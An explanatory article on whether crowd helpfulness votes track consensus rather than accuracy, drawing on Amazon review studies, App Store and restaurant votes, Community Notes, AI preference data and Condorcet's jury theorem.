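# Do Crowd Helpfulness Votes Reward Agreement with Consensus over Accuracy?

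## What helpfulness votes ask and where they are used

A helpfulness vote is a reader's judgment of whether someone else's text was helpful. The text may be a product review, an answer to a technical question, a chatbot's reply or a note that corrects a social media post. Websites collect these votes because they cost little to gather, then act on them. A shop moves some reviews to the top of the page, a platform decides which notes the public sees, and an AI company trains its model to produce more of what people liked.

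These uses assume that the vote count measures something about the text, but it may also measure how many voters already held the view the text expresses. This suspicion comes largely from research on book reviews. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009), in *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, found that Amazon users tended to judge a review less helpful the further its star rating was from the book's average, even when two reviews had nearly the same wording. If people vote on factual answers in the same way, a correct answer that surprises them will get fewer helpful votes than a familiar mistake, and anyone who uses the votes to rank answers, publish them or train models will spread the mistake.

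### What a voter may mean by "helpful"

An ordinary rating records one person's opinion of a thing, as when a reader gives a novel four stars. A helpfulness vote records another person's judgment of that opinion. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues put the question as "What did Z think of Y's opinion of X?" and compare it to a pollster asking how people feel about Barack Obama's position on taxes. The answer depends on what the respondent thinks of taxes, of Obama and of the position itself, and the pollster cannot tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

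At the time of their research, Amazon asked its customers "Was this review helpful to you?" and printed the result beside the review, for example "26 of 32 people found the following review helpful". The share of voters who called a text helpful is its helpfulness ratio, here 26/32, or 0.81. (A site needs both the yes and the no votes to compute it. One that records only "helpful" clicks has a count, which also grows with the number of people who happened to see the text.) Amazon did not define "helpful", and a voter who clicked yes could mean any of these:

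- The text is accurate. Accuracy means that a text is correct when someone checks it against something other than the votes, such as a measurement, an official record or a program that runs.
- The text is useful to this reader, for the decision or task at hand.
- The text matches what the voter already thinks. Voting on this ground is individual bias.
- The text matches what the group thinks, and voting on this ground is conformity. The group's view is the consensus: the average or most common opinion in the crowd, whether or not it is true.

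Someone with a nosebleed should lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for ten to fifteen minutes. They should not tilt their head back, because that lets blood run down the throat. Suppose someone posts this advice on a website, and most of the people who read it grew up being told the opposite.

Readers can cast the same helpfulness vote for different reasons. For example, four people might vote on an answer that advises against tilting the head back during a nosebleed. A nurse votes "helpful" because the answer matches her training. A man whose nose has been bleeding for half an hour believes the answer, but votes "not helpful" because he wanted to know when to see a doctor. A woman whose mother always told her to tilt her head back votes "not helpful" because she thinks the answer is wrong. A fourth reader has no opinion about nosebleeds, but he votes "not helpful" because every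 other answer on the page recommends tilting the head back, which makes this one seem unreliable to him. The website records one "helpful" vote and three "not helpful" votes, but not the reasons for them.

If ten people each vote for the answer they believe, and seven of them believe in tilting the head back, that wrong answer gets a helpfulness ratio of 0.70 and the correct answer, leaning forward, gets 0.30. Leaning forward is then a correct minority answer, meaning a correct answer that most of the voters disagree with.

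The woman in this example may be trying as hard as the nurse to judge accuracy, but she can only compare the answer with her own belief, which is false. When a voter cannot check an answer, judging its accuracy is much the same as judging whether she agrees with it. The two judgments can differ if she looks the matter up or if the text persuades her, as the detail about blood in the throat might. Asking people to vote on accuracy therefore does not guarantee that their votes measure it.

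Usefulness causes a different kind of confusion, because it is arguably what the vote is meant to measure. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues distinguish helpfulness in the narrow sense, whether a review helps someone decide on a purchase, from helpfulness "in the wild", which is whatever Amazon's users reward in practice. They discuss an earlier project in which Liu and colleagues had people re-rate 4,909 digital-camera reviews for thoroughness. The new ratings differed considerably from Amazon's votes, which could mean that the votes were poor or only that shoppers had a different standard. One review was rated a middling "fair" because it covered only some of the camera's features, but five of the six Amazon users who voted on it had called it helpful. Their votes seem reasonable for a short review that names the camera's main flaw. Even with a written standard, the two re-raters put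 about one review in eight into different categories.

### Four settings

A customer gives a product a star rating and writes a review, and other customers then vote on whether the review is helpful. Shops use the votes to choose which reviews a shopper sees first. Star ratings make it easy for researchers to compute the crowd's average opinion of a product and measure how far any one review departs from it, but establishing who is right is much harder. A claim that a battery lasts two hours can be tested, but a good part of most reviews describes an experience, and two customers can honestly report different ones.

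On programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down, and the score helps determine the order in which later visitors see them. The label on Stack Overflow's up arrow has long been "This answer is useful", so voters must decide for themselves how much accuracy matters to usefulness. The person who posted the question can also mark one answer as accepted, separately from the votes. Voters can often test a technical answer by running the code, a check that reviews don't allow, but they don't have to do so before voting. An answer can also go out of date while keeping the votes it received when it was correct.

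People vote on AI answers in two main ways. They rate a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or they compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. In a comparison, a wrong answer can win against a worse one. Records of these comparisons are called preference data, and one use for them is ranking models. Arena, a public website where visitors chat with AI models, compare them and vote, builds its leaderboard from these choices. Every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and by June 2026 the company's paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

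The other use is training. Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The model scores each answer to a prompt, and training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. In the usual formula, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the lead is one point. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. If the people who made the choices mistook a common error for the truth, the reward model will give the error a high score, because it has no other information about which answer was correct.

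Thumbs votes can also be used in training. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company also looks at thumbs votes and side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model on a small number of users before release. The voter is usually the person who asked the question, often because they did not know the answer. If users see no tally of other people's votes, they cannot follow it, which removes one way that conformity could affect votes, but their own biases still can.

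The fourth setting is Community Notes, the system of crowd-written corrections that X (then Twitter) launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, write notes on posts they find misleading, and other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Low ratings can keep a note from the public altogether, whereas on a shopping site they push a review down the page. During the pilot, X displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to vote along party lines, and X moved to a bridging algorithm, a counting rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

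X also raises a contributor's rating score when a rating matches the note's eventual status and lowers it when the two differ. Newcomers must reach a score of five before they may write notes, which gives those who want to write a reason to guess what others will decide. Much of what contributors now rate is written by AI. X began accepting automated notes in July 2025, and Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

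Meta has built its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, raters choose between "helpful" and "not helpful", and their ratings begin to count once they have submitted ten. A note is published only if people who have disagreed in the past agree on it; a simple majority is not enough. Other users can "like" or "dislike" a published note, but this does not affect whether it stays up. Meta reports more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats these figures with some suspicion because they show little about whether the notes work. Meta has also begun tests in sixteen Latin American countries, where it does not yet publish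 notes. TikTok opened a similar feature, Footnotes, to writers and raters in the United States in July 2025. Footnotes also relies on a bridging system. Presser (2025), TikTok's head of operations, wrote in *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* that nearly 80,000 people had qualified to contribute by then.

### Tracking consensus and punishing accuracy

Community Notes relies on agreement by design. Poynter (2025) observed that its only measure of success is whether people with a variety of perspectives found the note helpful. It doesn't measure accuracy separately. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this approach with traditional fact-checking, which aims at an objective truth that evidence can establish. Some fact-checkers regard the reliance on agreement as a defect. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta says Community Notes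 is bigger than fact-checking* that she worries Meta's programme "can't actually prioritize accurate information".

Still, consensus is often a sensible guide. When people's mistakes are independent, they largely cancel out in the average. A lone one-star review of a kettle that four hundred customers liked may well come from someone who received a broken one, and a shopper is right to discount it. On matters of taste, the average opinion helps a shopper predict whether she will enjoy the book. Relying on the crowd also spares a platform from deciding who counts as an expert, and the crowd often reaches the same conclusion as experts. Earlier research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found substantial agreement between Community Notes contributors and professional fact-checkers. Consensus is less reliable when many people make the same mistake for the same reason, as with the nosebleed.

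For this reason, "votes track consensus" and "votes punish accuracy" are different claims. If the consensus were right on ninety of a hundred factual questions, votes that rewarded only agreement would put the correct answer first on those ninety and would seem to measure accuracy rather well. On the other ten, they would rank a correct minority answer below the wrong consensus answer. Votes can also favour wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with consensus, for instance because voters prefer long or confident-sounding answers.

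The two claims need different evidence. A researcher can show that votes track consensus without knowing the truth, but needs the votes, the crowd's opinions and some way to hold the text constant, so that better writing cannot explain the difference in votes. Testing whether votes penalize accuracy requires questions whose answers are known independently of the votes. The test also needs enough questions that the crowd gets wrong, because when the crowd is right, an answer that agrees with it is also accurate.

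Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues say their results do not fit the explanation that Amazon's voters are judging a product's real quality, which happens to match its average rating. They add that it would be interesting to control for product quality directly. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for books, since books have no correct star rating.

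## Testing whether votes follow agreement or content

Amazon's book reviews are well suited to testing whether votes track consensus. Their star ratings let researchers measure each review's deviation, which is the distance between its rating and the book's average. Because some reviewers copy one another, the same text sometimes appears on two different books, and its rating may match the average for one but not the other.

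Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used all of this in four steps, which anyone can repeat on a site where texts express a measurable opinion and enough people vote. The steps cannot test accuracy, since books have no correct star rating, but they can show whether two equally well-written reviews get different votes because of the opinions they express.

Collecting the data took some care. Amazon's data service answered only queries about particular books, so the researchers requested up to 4,000 best-selling titles in each of 3,855 categories. They then removed alternative editions, because Amazon prints the same reviews beside the hardcover and the paperback, and these automatic duplicates would have looked like copying. That left 674,018 books with 4,043,103 reviews. The researchers analysed the 1,008,466 reviews that had at least ten votes. (A ratio computed from two or three votes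 is mostly noise.)

### Four explanations to tell apart

The researchers wanted to compare several explanations, including conformity and individual bias. Another comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who reported in her 1983 paper "Brilliant but Cruel" that people see negative reviewers as more intelligent and expert than positive ones. If Amazon's voters saw reviewers the same way, harsh reviews would get higher helpfulness ratios than generous ones.

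Voters may also respond only to the text. People who give unusual star ratings might write worse reviews, in which case reviews with ratings further from the consensus would get fewer helpful votes even if no voter cared about the stars. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues call this explanation a straw man, but they could not rule it out without holding the text constant.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

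| Explanation | Reviews equally far above and below the average | Books that divide readers | Same text at different distances from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Equal ratios | The average rating does best | The closer copy does better |
| Individual bias | The side with more voters does better | The average rating can do worst | The copy that more voters agree with does better |
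| Brilliant but cruel | The lower rating does better | Low ratings do best | The harsher copy does better |
| Text quality alone | No prediction | No prediction | Both copies do equally well |

### Distance from the average

The first step is to plot the helpfulness ratio against the absolute deviation, ignoring whether a review's rating is above or below the average. On Amazon, the median ratio fell steadily as the deviation grew, and even small differences in deviation changed it noticeably.

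The researchers computed each book's average rating from the reviews they had collected. A voter may have seen a different figure, because Amazon rounded its displayed average to the nearest half star and some reviews arrived after the vote. Rounding matters little, since the researchers' averages, when rounded the same way, differed from Amazon's by only 0.02 stars on average. Timing is harder to account for because Amazon did not publish the dates of votes. A site today can avoid this problem by storing the average displayed at the time of each vote.

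A falling curve is consistent with conformity but does not rule out the other explanations. Reviews one star below the average could have high helpfulness ratios while those one star above had ratios low enough to pull the combined figure down. Step 2 therefore measures deviations above and below the average separately. The researchers found that ratios fell on both sides, but more for reviews below the average. For a book averaging four stars, a five-star review tended to have a higher ratio than a three-star review.

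This is the opposite of what "brilliant but cruel" predicts. It also counts against the conformity hypothesis, because a voter who cares only about closeness to the average should treat the two reviews alike. Saying that voters conform but also like positive reviews only restates the result without explaining why they like them.

### Books that divide their readers

Individual bias can produce the same falling curve as conformity. Suppose that 100 people vote on the reviews of a book, and each votes a review helpful only if it gives the star rating they would give. Ten of them would give the book two stars, 25 would give it three, 40 would give it four and 25 would give it five, for an average of 3.8. A four-star review then gets 40 helpful votes, three-star and five-star reviews get 25 each, and a two-star review gets ten. The reviews near the average get the most votes even though no voter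 has looked at the average.

The two explanations predict different votes when opinions are divided. Suppose 55 people would give a book five stars, 40 would give it one star and five would give it three. The average is 3.3, so voters who wanted to stay near the average would favour a three-star review. Under individual bias, only the five people who would give the book three stars themselves would vote for that review.

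For Step 3 the researchers therefore sorted books by the variance of their star ratings, the average squared distance from the mean. A book whose ratings are half one-star and half five-star has a variance of 4, the highest possible. When the variance was very low, reviews at the average had the highest helpfulness ratios. At a variance of about 1, reviews slightly above the average had a small advantage. At 3 or more, reviews on both sides of the average did better than reviews at the average, and the highest ratios were on the positive side.

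The researchers showed that a simple model of individual bias can produce this whole sequence. It divides voters into a positive group, with share *p*, and a negative group, with share 1 − *p*. The overall mean opinion is μ, and the distance between the two groups' means is α, which the researchers call the controversy level. The positive group's mean is μ + (1 − *p*)α and the negative group's is μ − *p*α, so the overall mean stays at μ however far apart the groups move. If *f* and *g* are the curves that describe how opinions spread within the positive and negative groups, the curve for all voters is

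*h*(*x*) = *p f*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*x*).

Each voter calls a review helpful if its rating is within a small distance of their own opinion. The share of voters who call an *x*-star review helpful is then roughly proportional to *h*(*x*).

For example, let 60% of voters be positive, let the overall mean be 3.5 stars, and let each group's opinions follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the groups apart gives these results:

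| Distance between groups | Group means | Variance of all opinions | Rating with most approval | Approval at 3.5 stars, as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 stars | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.31 | 3.52 | Almost 100% |
| 1 star | 3.9 and 2.9 | 0.49 | 3.77 | 94% |
| 3 stars | 4.7 and 1.7 | 2.41 | 4.70 | 6% |

When the groups are half a star apart, they form a single peak, and the best rating is just above the average. At one star apart there is still one peak, but at a higher rating, towards the larger group. When the groups are three stars apart, almost nobody holds the average opinion of 3.5 stars, and the curve there is about one seventeenth as high as at 4.7. A second peak at 1.7 stars is two thirds as high as the one at 4.7, because the negative group is two thirds the size of the positive one.

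The model matches the shape of the Amazon data better than the size of the differences between reviews. If a 4.7-star review had a helpfulness ratio of 0.90, the model would give a 3.5-star review about 0.05. Real voters are probably far more forgiving, since the average ratio on Amazon's American site was 0.72.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues proved that the pattern holds for any two curves, not just normal ones, that each have a single peak, are symmetrical about it and have a continuous second derivative. For any such curves and any split between the groups, there is a distance between the group means below which *h* has one peak, somewhere between the means, and a larger distance above which *h* dips between them.

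Each curve bends downwards near its own peak. If the peaks are close enough together, both curves bend downwards everywhere between them, so their sum does too and can have only one peak there. If the peaks are far enough apart, both curves are almost zero at the overall mean, so their sum is lower there than at either group's own peak.

Another theorem explains why the best rating is slightly above the average when the groups are close. If both groups' curves have the same shape, and that shape meets a condition on its higher derivatives, as the normal curve does, the peak lies between the overall mean and the larger group's mean. If the curves were parabolas, the two groups' pulls would balance exactly at the overall mean. A normal curve flattens as it falls, so the smaller group, whose mean is further away, pulls less strongly than it would if its curve were a parabola.

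The researchers do not claim that only their model fits. For example, voters who conformed to the camp they felt they belonged to, rather than to the overall average, would also produce two humps. Step 3 does rule out the possibility that all voters favour reviews near the overall average.

The same patterns appeared on Amazon's sites in Britain, Germany and Japan, where different populations wrote and judged the reviews. The one exception was that the higher hump for Japan's most divisive books was on the negative side, which in the model would mean that negative voters outnumbered positive ones.

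### Copied reviews

None of these steps holds the text constant. Asking people to re-rate a million reviews for quality would be slow and subjective. A program trained to judge quality would not solve the problem either, because when it disagreed with the voters, nobody could tell which was wrong.

To separate the effect of agreement from that of content, the researchers looked for reviews that people had copied from one book to another. Using plagiarism-detection software, they found 8,313 pairs of reviews on different books in which at least 70% of the sentences nearly matched. They allowed near matches because copiers often change a few words to suit the new book. For example, a review promising readers of *Sing 'n Learn Chinese* a "skull splitting migraine headache" also appeared on *Sing 'n Learn Korean* with the name of the language changed. On the Chinese course, 26 of 30 voters found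 it helpful (0.87), and on the Korean course, 7 of 11 did (0.64).

Across all the pairs, the average difference in helpfulness ratio was close to zero. In many pairs, however, both copies were about equally far from their books' averages, so there was no reason to expect a difference, and the near-zero result does not show that only the text matters. The researchers therefore sorted the copies by absolute deviation, in half-star steps from 0 to 3.5, and compared each step with every other.

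They used the Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines the comparisons into a single odds ratio and gives more weight to those with more data. They called a difference significant when the 95% confidence interval excluded 1, which means equal odds of a helpful vote. Most of the 28 possible comparisons were significant, and in all of them the copy closer to the average did better. Chance would produce only one or two significant results, and they would not all be in the same direction.

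Keeping the sign of the deviation gave similar results but left more gaps, because the same pairs were spread across twice as many categories. All but one of the significant results favoured the copy closer to the average. When two copies were equally far from the average on opposite sides, any significant difference favoured the more positive one.

This is strong evidence that voters do not respond only to the quality of the writing. It is weaker evidence that they respond only to agreement, because the same text can suit one book better than another. A complaint about dull exercises may be fair to the Chinese course and unfair to the Korean one. Voters on the Korean course's page would then have a good reason to rate the review less helpful, and the unfair copy might also be the one further from the average. There were also too few pairs to sort by variance, so the copied reviews cannot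 be used to separate conformity from individual bias.

Anyone repeating the method on another site should therefore check whether each copy makes sense where it appears. They should also sort the pairs by deviation before comparing them, because averaging all the pairs together may hide a real effect.

### Changing the average on purpose

An experiment can avoid the problem of fit by varying the average rating that people see. In *The Influence of Mean Product Ratings on Review Judgments and Search*, Katz and Bartels (2022) showed people reviews of a blender or a book with a summary of the product's ratings. They randomly set the average in the summary to two, three or four stars. In their largest study, 3,603 people each saw one review and rated how helpful it would be in deciding whether to buy the product, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

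Ratings fell by 0.41 points for each star of distance between the review and the displayed average. A two-star review would score about 0.8 points lower beside an average of four stars than beside an average of two. Each person saw a randomly chosen average, so neither the quality of the reviews nor the kind of reader can explain the difference.

Katz and Bartels also varied the total number of reviews (84 or 984) and whether the most common rating matched the average. Neither had a significant effect. If readers were looking for the typical customer's experience, the most common rating should have mattered.

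In three further studies, each person judged five reviews, one at each rating from one to five stars. The drop for each star of distance from the average was 0.30 points among 388 people, 0.31 among 630 and 0.47 among 600. People also said that the text mattered less to them, relative to the stars, the further a review was from the average. This shift was small, at 0.16 points per star on a seven-point scale, and the finding assumes that people know what influenced them.

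When people could choose which reviews to open, the displayed average also affected their choice. For each extra star in the average, the mean rating of the reviews they opened rose by 0.26 stars. It would have risen by a full star if they had opened only reviews that matched the average, so most people apparently opened some that differed from it. Still, a review far from the average may lose some readers before anyone votes on it.

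Katz and Bartels describe their results as confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits what one already believes. Their participants had never used the blender, so their beliefs about it came largely from the average on the screen. This makes conformity and individual bias almost impossible to tell apart, because participants had only just adopted the group's opinion as their own.

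The experiments add a cause missing from the two-group model, in which voters ignore the average and vote according to opinions they already hold. Katz and Bartels showed that the displayed average itself can change people's judgments. Both causes can operate on the same page, and a site that hides the average would still not remove the opinions voters bring with them. The average is also not the only influence on the page, since *Was this review helpful to you?* (Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims, 2014) found that Amazon users do not judge each review in isolation.

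### Votes in the App Store

The experiments used a few products and invented summaries, so evidence from real votes with known dates is useful. Yin, Mitra and Zhang (2016), in *When Do Consumers Value Positive vs. Negative Reviews?*, recorded the reviews and votes for popular apps in Apple's App Store every day for 62 days in 2013, covering 106,045 reviews of 505 apps. Daily tracking let them use an app's average rating on the day of each vote, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could not do for books.

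They began with older reviews that received no new votes during the 62 days. After they accounted for the length and age of the review, how hard it was to read and several features of the app, each star between a review's rating and the average lowered the odds of a helpful vote by 24%. Among votes cast during the study, each star lowered the odds by 38%. About 76% of those votes were "helpful", so a typical review's share of helpful votes would drop from 76% to about 66% if its rating were one star further from the average.

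Few reviews receive any votes, and those that do may be unusual. To check for this, Yin and colleagues compared 7,572 votes with 15,796 similar reviews that appeared on the same pages on the same days but received no vote. Deviation from the consensus still lowered the odds of a vote by about 28%.

The penalty was smaller for apps that divided their users. In the estimates from the dated votes, one star of deviation cut the odds by about 42% when an app's ratings had a standard deviation of 1, and by about 23% when it was 1.5. Yin and colleagues suggest that readers have less confidence in an average when the ratings are scattered. Individual bias would also predict a smaller penalty, because a divided audience contains more people who agree with an outlying review. These data cannot show which explanation is right, but both fit the Amazon result that reviews near the average lose their advantage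 on divisive books.

They also examined a small number of votes on apps with too few ratings for the store to show an average. Deviation had a weaker effect there, as one would expect if displaying the average contributes to the effect. But new apps with few ratings differ from established ones in other ways, so the random assignment in Katz and Bartels' experiments is better evidence on this point.

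### Do readers prefer negative reviews?

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether people find positive or negative reviews more helpful. Yin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the products' average ratings. If an app averages four stars, a five-star review is one star from the average and a one-star review is three stars from it, so a penalty for deviation will make positive reviews look more helpful. If the app averages two stars, negative reviews have the advantage. They did find this pattern, with higher ratings helping a review when the app's average was four or five stars, hurting it when the average was one or two, and making no difference at three.

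Most products online have high average ratings, so researchers who use real votes tend to find that positive reviews get more helpful votes. Laboratory studies that show participants a review without an average rating often find the opposite. Yin and colleagues think the laboratory result occurs because people pay more attention to risks when they have no earlier belief to protect.

Quaschning, Pandelaere and Vermeir (2015), in *When Consistency Matters*, found a similar pattern in 1,300 Amazon reviews of 117 books. When a book averaged about 4.7 stars, each extra star in a review raised its helpfulness by about 14 percentage points. When the average was about 3.5, extra stars had no detectable effect.

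Distance from the average does not fully explain helpfulness votes, however. On Amazon's American site, positive reviews were rated more helpful than negative ones equally far from the average. Katz and Bartels' experiments found the opposite. After they accounted for distance, each extra star lowered a review's helpfulness by 0.13 to 0.22 points. Their largest study implies that when the average is four stars, a three-star review would score 0.34 points higher than a five-star review.

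The most likely reason is that different people were judging. Many visitors to a book's page already like the author or the subject, and in the two-group model a positive majority is enough to favor positive reviews. Katz and Bartels' participants had no attachment to the blender and may have wanted to know what could go wrong with it. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, so it would be unwise to assume that voters on a new site will favor either positive or negative reviews.

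### Which votes a site counts

More recent studies of real votes have less consistent results, partly because sites collect different kinds of votes. Mauro, Ardissono and Petrone (2020), in *User and Item-aware Estimation of Review Helpfulness*, studied Yelp reviews, 10,081 of hotels and other accommodation and 65,120 of restaurants and other food businesses. Yelp's readers can mark a review "useful", "funny" or "cool", but they cannot vote against it. Mauro and colleagues added up the three kinds of votes and found no penalty for reviews whose ratings deviated from a business's average. For hotels, reviews further from the average received slightly more votes. For food businesses, deviation added so little that it does not appear in the fitted model.

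This does not necessarily contradict the Amazon result, because a count of positive votes measures something different from a helpfulness ratio. Suppose that 20 people vote on a review close to the average and 16 find it helpful, while 40 vote on an outlying review and 24 find it helpful. The outlying review has the lower ratio (0.60 against 0.80) but the higher count (24 against 16). Something like this may happen in practice. In a simple version of their App Store analysis, Yin and colleagues found that outlying reviews were more likely to attract a vote but that the vote was less likely to be "helpful". Mauro and colleagues also describe a 2017 study of Amazon by Wu, in which higher star ratings went with a higher share of helpful votes but fewer of them.

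The funny and cool votes further complicate the test, because a harsh one-star review of a popular restaurant can be funny without helping anyone choose where to eat.

If readers penalize outlying opinions mainly by voting against them, the effect should show up in the "not helpful" votes. Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores*, examined the two kinds of vote separately for 157,285 reviews from a large restaurant site in Asia, with records of how often people had read each one. Longer reviews and reviews with more photographs got more "helpful" votes. The star rating significantly predicted "not helpful" votes, but length, number of photographs, topic and readability did not.

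Yu and colleagues estimated that "not helpful" votes were least common for reviews of about four stars, close to the average restaurant's rating of 3.87. A one-star review would get about 2.4 times as many "not helpful" votes as a four-star review with the same readership and other features. They did not measure each review's distance from its own restaurant's average, so this only indirectly supports a deviation penalty. "Helpful" votes showed no similar peak near the average.

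Some "not helpful" votes may have little to do with the review at all. Users who had received a larger share of them in one month cast more of them in the next. Yu and colleagues attribute this to people restoring their emotional balance after criticism, though retaliation seems a simpler description. (Voters were anonymous, so users could not aim at the person who had voted against them.)

"Not helpful" votes were also very rare. The average review had 5.98 "helpful" votes and 0.02 "not helpful" votes, or about one of the latter for every 50 reviews. With so few, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of length or readability. Helpfulness ratios may mislead on any site with a similar imbalance, because two or three annoyed voters could determine which reviews have the lowest ratios.

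### When it is reasonable to discount an outlier

Voters who mark down an outlying review may have good reason to doubt it. Suppose a reader thinks that nine in ten reviewers honestly report what a kettle is like, while the tenth has a private reason for his rating and is equally likely to give any number of stars. The kettle is good, so honest reviewers give it one star only 1% of the time and five stars 60% of the time.

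The probability that a review is honest and gives one star is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The probability that it comes from a reviewer with a private reason and gives one star is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. A reader who sees a one-star review should therefore put the chance of a private reason at about 69%, compared with about 4% for a five-star review. She has good reason to find the one-star review less helpful, even if it is well written and she has no wish to agree with anyone.

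Quaschning and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They showed 160 students in Ghent a page with four restaurant reviews and asked them to rate how helpful one of them was. That review was either positive or negative, and its wording stayed the same while the researchers changed the other three. The positive review scored 5.46 out of 7 on a mostly positive page and 4.42 on a mostly negative one. The negative review scored 5.12 on a mostly negative page and 4.09 on a mostly positive one. When the page was evenly split, the two reviews scored about the same.

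The students also answered questions about the restaurant and the reviewer. They tended to attribute a review to the restaurant when it agreed with the others and to the reviewer when it disagreed. These answers accounted statistically for almost all of the effect of agreement on helpfulness. This evidence is less direct than it seems, though, because some questions asked whether the restaurant was popular or superior. The other three reviews would influence those answers regardless of what the student attributed the fourth to.

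A second experiment, with 140 people, gives better support. An ordinary positive review scored 5.49 when it agreed with most of the others and 4.37 when it disagreed with all of them. When the researchers labelled the same review as an expert's, the scores were 5.40 and 5.19, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants simply disliked disagreement, they should have marked down the expert's dissenting review too. They seem to have needed a reason, such as the expert label, to take a dissenting review seriously.

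Outlying reviews are arguably more valuable than the rest, since another four-star review of a blender that already averages four stars tells a shopper little new. Quaschning and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Wu that did find inconsistent reviews more helpful. In that study, the page identified the review as the latest one, and readers may have inferred that the product had changed. This again gave them a reason to think the dissenting reviewer knew something the others did not.

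This reasoning fails when the other reviewers share a mistake. In the kettle calculation, the reader learned what honest reports look like from the reviews already on the page. If those reviewers had all misread the same instruction, she would use the same arithmetic to dismiss the one who read it correctly. She would vote the same way whether the other reviewers were right or wrong, and star ratings cannot show which they were. Quaschning and colleagues created their negative reviews by swapping the adjectives in the positive ones, so there was no real meal to show which reviewer was right.

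## Checking votes against known right answers

Amazon voters favoured reviews close to the average rating, but nobody could tell whether those reviews were right. When questions have known answers, an auditor can check how often the top-voted answer is correct. The result depends on how often individual voters are right and whether they make the same mistakes.

### From one voter to a majority

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about majority votes. In the theorem, voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one. The voters are also independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to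 have a correct majority, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

If each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Adding two voters to a group of 2*m* + 1 shows why. The newcomers can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and they both vote for the losing side. Let *q* = 1 − *p*, and let *C* be the number of ways the group can split *m* + 1 to *m*. The probability that the newcomers correct a wrong majority is *C* *p*^*m* *q*^(*m*+1) × *p*², and the probability that they overturn a correct one is *C* *p*^(*m*+1) *q*^*m* × *q*². The first is *p*/*q* times the second. When *p* is 0.6, the newcomers are 1.5 times as likely to help as to harm.

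When *p* is 0.4, the ratio is reversed and each new pair is more likely to do harm than good. A majority of 101 voters is then right only about 2% of the time, so asking one random voter, who is right 40% of the time, would be better. The same problem applies to the nosebleed example, where three people in ten believed the correct advice. Asking more people like them would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

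### When voters make the same mistake

People who vote in secret and never meet may still not vote independently. They may have learned first aid from the same television programme, read the same misleading headline or reasoned from the same plausible assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls these influences common causes. Common causes tend to make people right or wrong together, so their errors don't cancel out.

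In the extreme case, all 101 voters copy one source that is right 60% of the time, so their majority is also right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

A crowd can do worse than one of its members. Suppose the common causes of people's votes are helpful on half the questions, where each voter has an 80% chance of being right. On the other half they are misleading, and each voter's chance is 40%. A single voter is right 60% of the time overall. The majority vote of 101 such voters is right on nearly all of the first half but about 2% of the second, or 51% overall.

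With five voters the figure would be 63%, higher than with one voter or 101. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematical analysis to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when tasks vary in difficulty. Most people in a small sample sometimes happen to know the answer, even when most of the population is wrong. This is a weak reason to count fewer votes, though, because a site's operators cannot tell which samples those are.

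Later versions of the jury theorem allow for common causes that influence many votes. If votes are independent once these causes are taken into account, the crowd's accuracy approaches a fixed limit as more people vote. That limit is the share of questions on which the causes make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they make right and wrong votes equally likely.

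### An audit of 1,000 questions

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. On 800 of them, each voter is right with probability 0.7. On the other 200, a popular misconception lowers the probability to 0.35. The voters are otherwise independent. The table shows how many correct majorities to expect:

| Voters per question | Correct on the 800 | Correct on the 200 | Overall accuracy |
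|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 70 | 63% |
| 11 | 737 | 30 | 77% |
| 25 | 786 | 12 | 80% |
| 101 | 800 | 0 | 80% |

Increasing the crowd from one voter to 101 raises overall accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the majority is wrong on almost every question where only a minority knows the answer, and even a million voters would still score 80%.

Readers can tell little from the size of the majority about whether the winning answer is correct. With 101 voters, the winning answer gets about 71 votes on a typical question from the 800 and about 66 on a typical question from the 200. A reader who sees only the tally would be almost as confident in the misconception as in the correct answer.

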